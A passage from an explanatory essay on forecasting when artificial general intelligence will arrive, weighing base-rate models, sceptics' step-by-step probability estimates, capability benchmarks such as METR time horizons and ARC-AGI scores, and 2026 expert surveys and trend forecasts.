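| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

The chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen by more than a third in every row, mostly because ten years remain instead of sixteen. The last column shows the effect of the six extra failures alone. In the 1 in 300 row, those failures lower a sixteen-year forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

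The calculation leaves out the growth of research and everything learned about AI since 1956. If research has kept growing at 11 per cent a year, Davidson's method of counting it raises the chance by 2036 from 2.6 per cent to about 5 per cent, but this still leaves out what the systems can do. He intended the framework as a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence.

### The case for caution

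Sceptics also make several arguments that don't depend on how long people have been trying. One breaks the goal into steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones succeed.

| Step needed by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
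| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production expands enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying so many is almost bound to give a low answer, since even ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each give only 11 per cent. They think their method is fair because they allow for each step to make later ones easier or harder and don't assume any particular kind of algorithm.

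Their goal is also much harder than AGI as Davidson defines it, because it includes physical work and requires the systems to be in use already on a large scale. If we drop the robots, the mass production and the five possible derailments, the first three steps have a joint probability of 3.8 per cent. The least likely of the three is getting the cost of running the system low enough, and their estimate for it depends heavily on how much computing the brain does. They put this at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ that Davidson used in one of his examples. They allow for a very wide error in either direction, but anyone who starts from Davidson's figure should give this step a much higher probability.

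Past failure plays only a small part in their estimate. They mention that robots still can't do basic tasks after decades of effort, but they give that step a 60 per cent chance because the trend is good and AGI would speed up progress.

Other sceptics argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the wrong approach. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, much of the recent growth in effort resembles the work on zinc selenide before the blue LED and would contribute little to AGI. Success would require another idea and then years to develop it.

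Sceptics also point to results outside the laboratory. In research reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. This suggests that writing code was only one of the constraints on those projects.

Some sceptics go further and put the chance of AGI by the early 2030s below 0.1 per cent. In a model with one virtual success and 70 failed years, a 0.1 per cent chance over the next seven years requires a first-trial probability of about 1 in 7,000, so the failures can explain very little of the doubt. Justifying a figure that low requires very strong evidence that today's methods cannot work and that no replacement could be developed in time.

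### The case for expecting AGI sooner

The main reply is that AI systems have been improving quickly on many kinds of tests. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 in 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure beyond 16 hours.

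Sceptics used to cite the ARC-AGI puzzles, which most people find easy and AI systems found very hard. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the third version in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI system was about 0.5 per cent. By September it was 63 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions.

Still, none of these scores measures the distance left to AGI. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear, checkable results, so a system could do a month-long programming job and be unable to run a small office. Dreyfus's warning about the tree-climber still applies, but with less force than in 1965, when a program that did well at one thing could usually do nothing else.

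Another reply is that an approach can rise quickly. In 2018, hardly anyone outside the field had read the few papers on large language models. Seven years later, companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and language models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. So even if today's approach fails, its replacement might not take decades. Researchers would also start with far more computing power and better software than they had in 2018.

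This is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that a new approach must take longer than seven years. But it is only one example, and people remember it because it succeeded so well. Language models also built on decades of work on neural networks, and by most accounts they still weren't AGI after those seven years.

Failed predictions are weak evidence for either side. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton thought that AI would outperform radiologists within about five years, but hospitals still employ them. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. It didn't, but by Anthropic's count its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. That figure covers only one company, which itself develops AI.

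Both sides can accept the same seventy years of failure and disagree almost entirely about how much more likely the AI systems of 2026 are in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 than in one where it doesn't. If they are three times as likely, Bayes' rule raises the 2.6 per cent estimate to about 7 per cent. If they are ten times as likely, the estimate rises to 21 per cent, and if they are equally likely, it stays at 2.6 per cent.

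### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for a group of forecasters with excellent track records was 2047. If we treat the experts' medians as a single forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

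The institute's definition of AGI is also demanding, since a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Some people would call a system AGI long before it met that standard. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects much faster progress, relies more on trends. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace held, the length would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028. The project's first milestone is automating an AI company's coding, and the rest of its forecast depends on how much that would speed up AI research. The 2028 date is not a forecast of AGI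 as the institute defines it. The experts and the project disagree about the pace of progress, but their forecasts also differ because they address different questions.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the Spanish newspaper Expansión ran the headline "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this. Astra had solved nearly all of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles in tests that used OpenAI's own tools, but the foundation said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI.

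Under Davidson's definition, AGI is probably not here yet. Software that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person wouldn't need much help with a day's work. But according to OpenAI figures that Help Net Security reported that month, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's AI agents completed successfully. Someone who only requires AGI to beat most people on a wide range of written tests can reasonably say that it is already here.

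For that person, the attempts have now succeeded, after about seventy years. This would not have astonished even someone who started out fairly sceptical. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gave a 19 per cent chance of success within the first seventy years.
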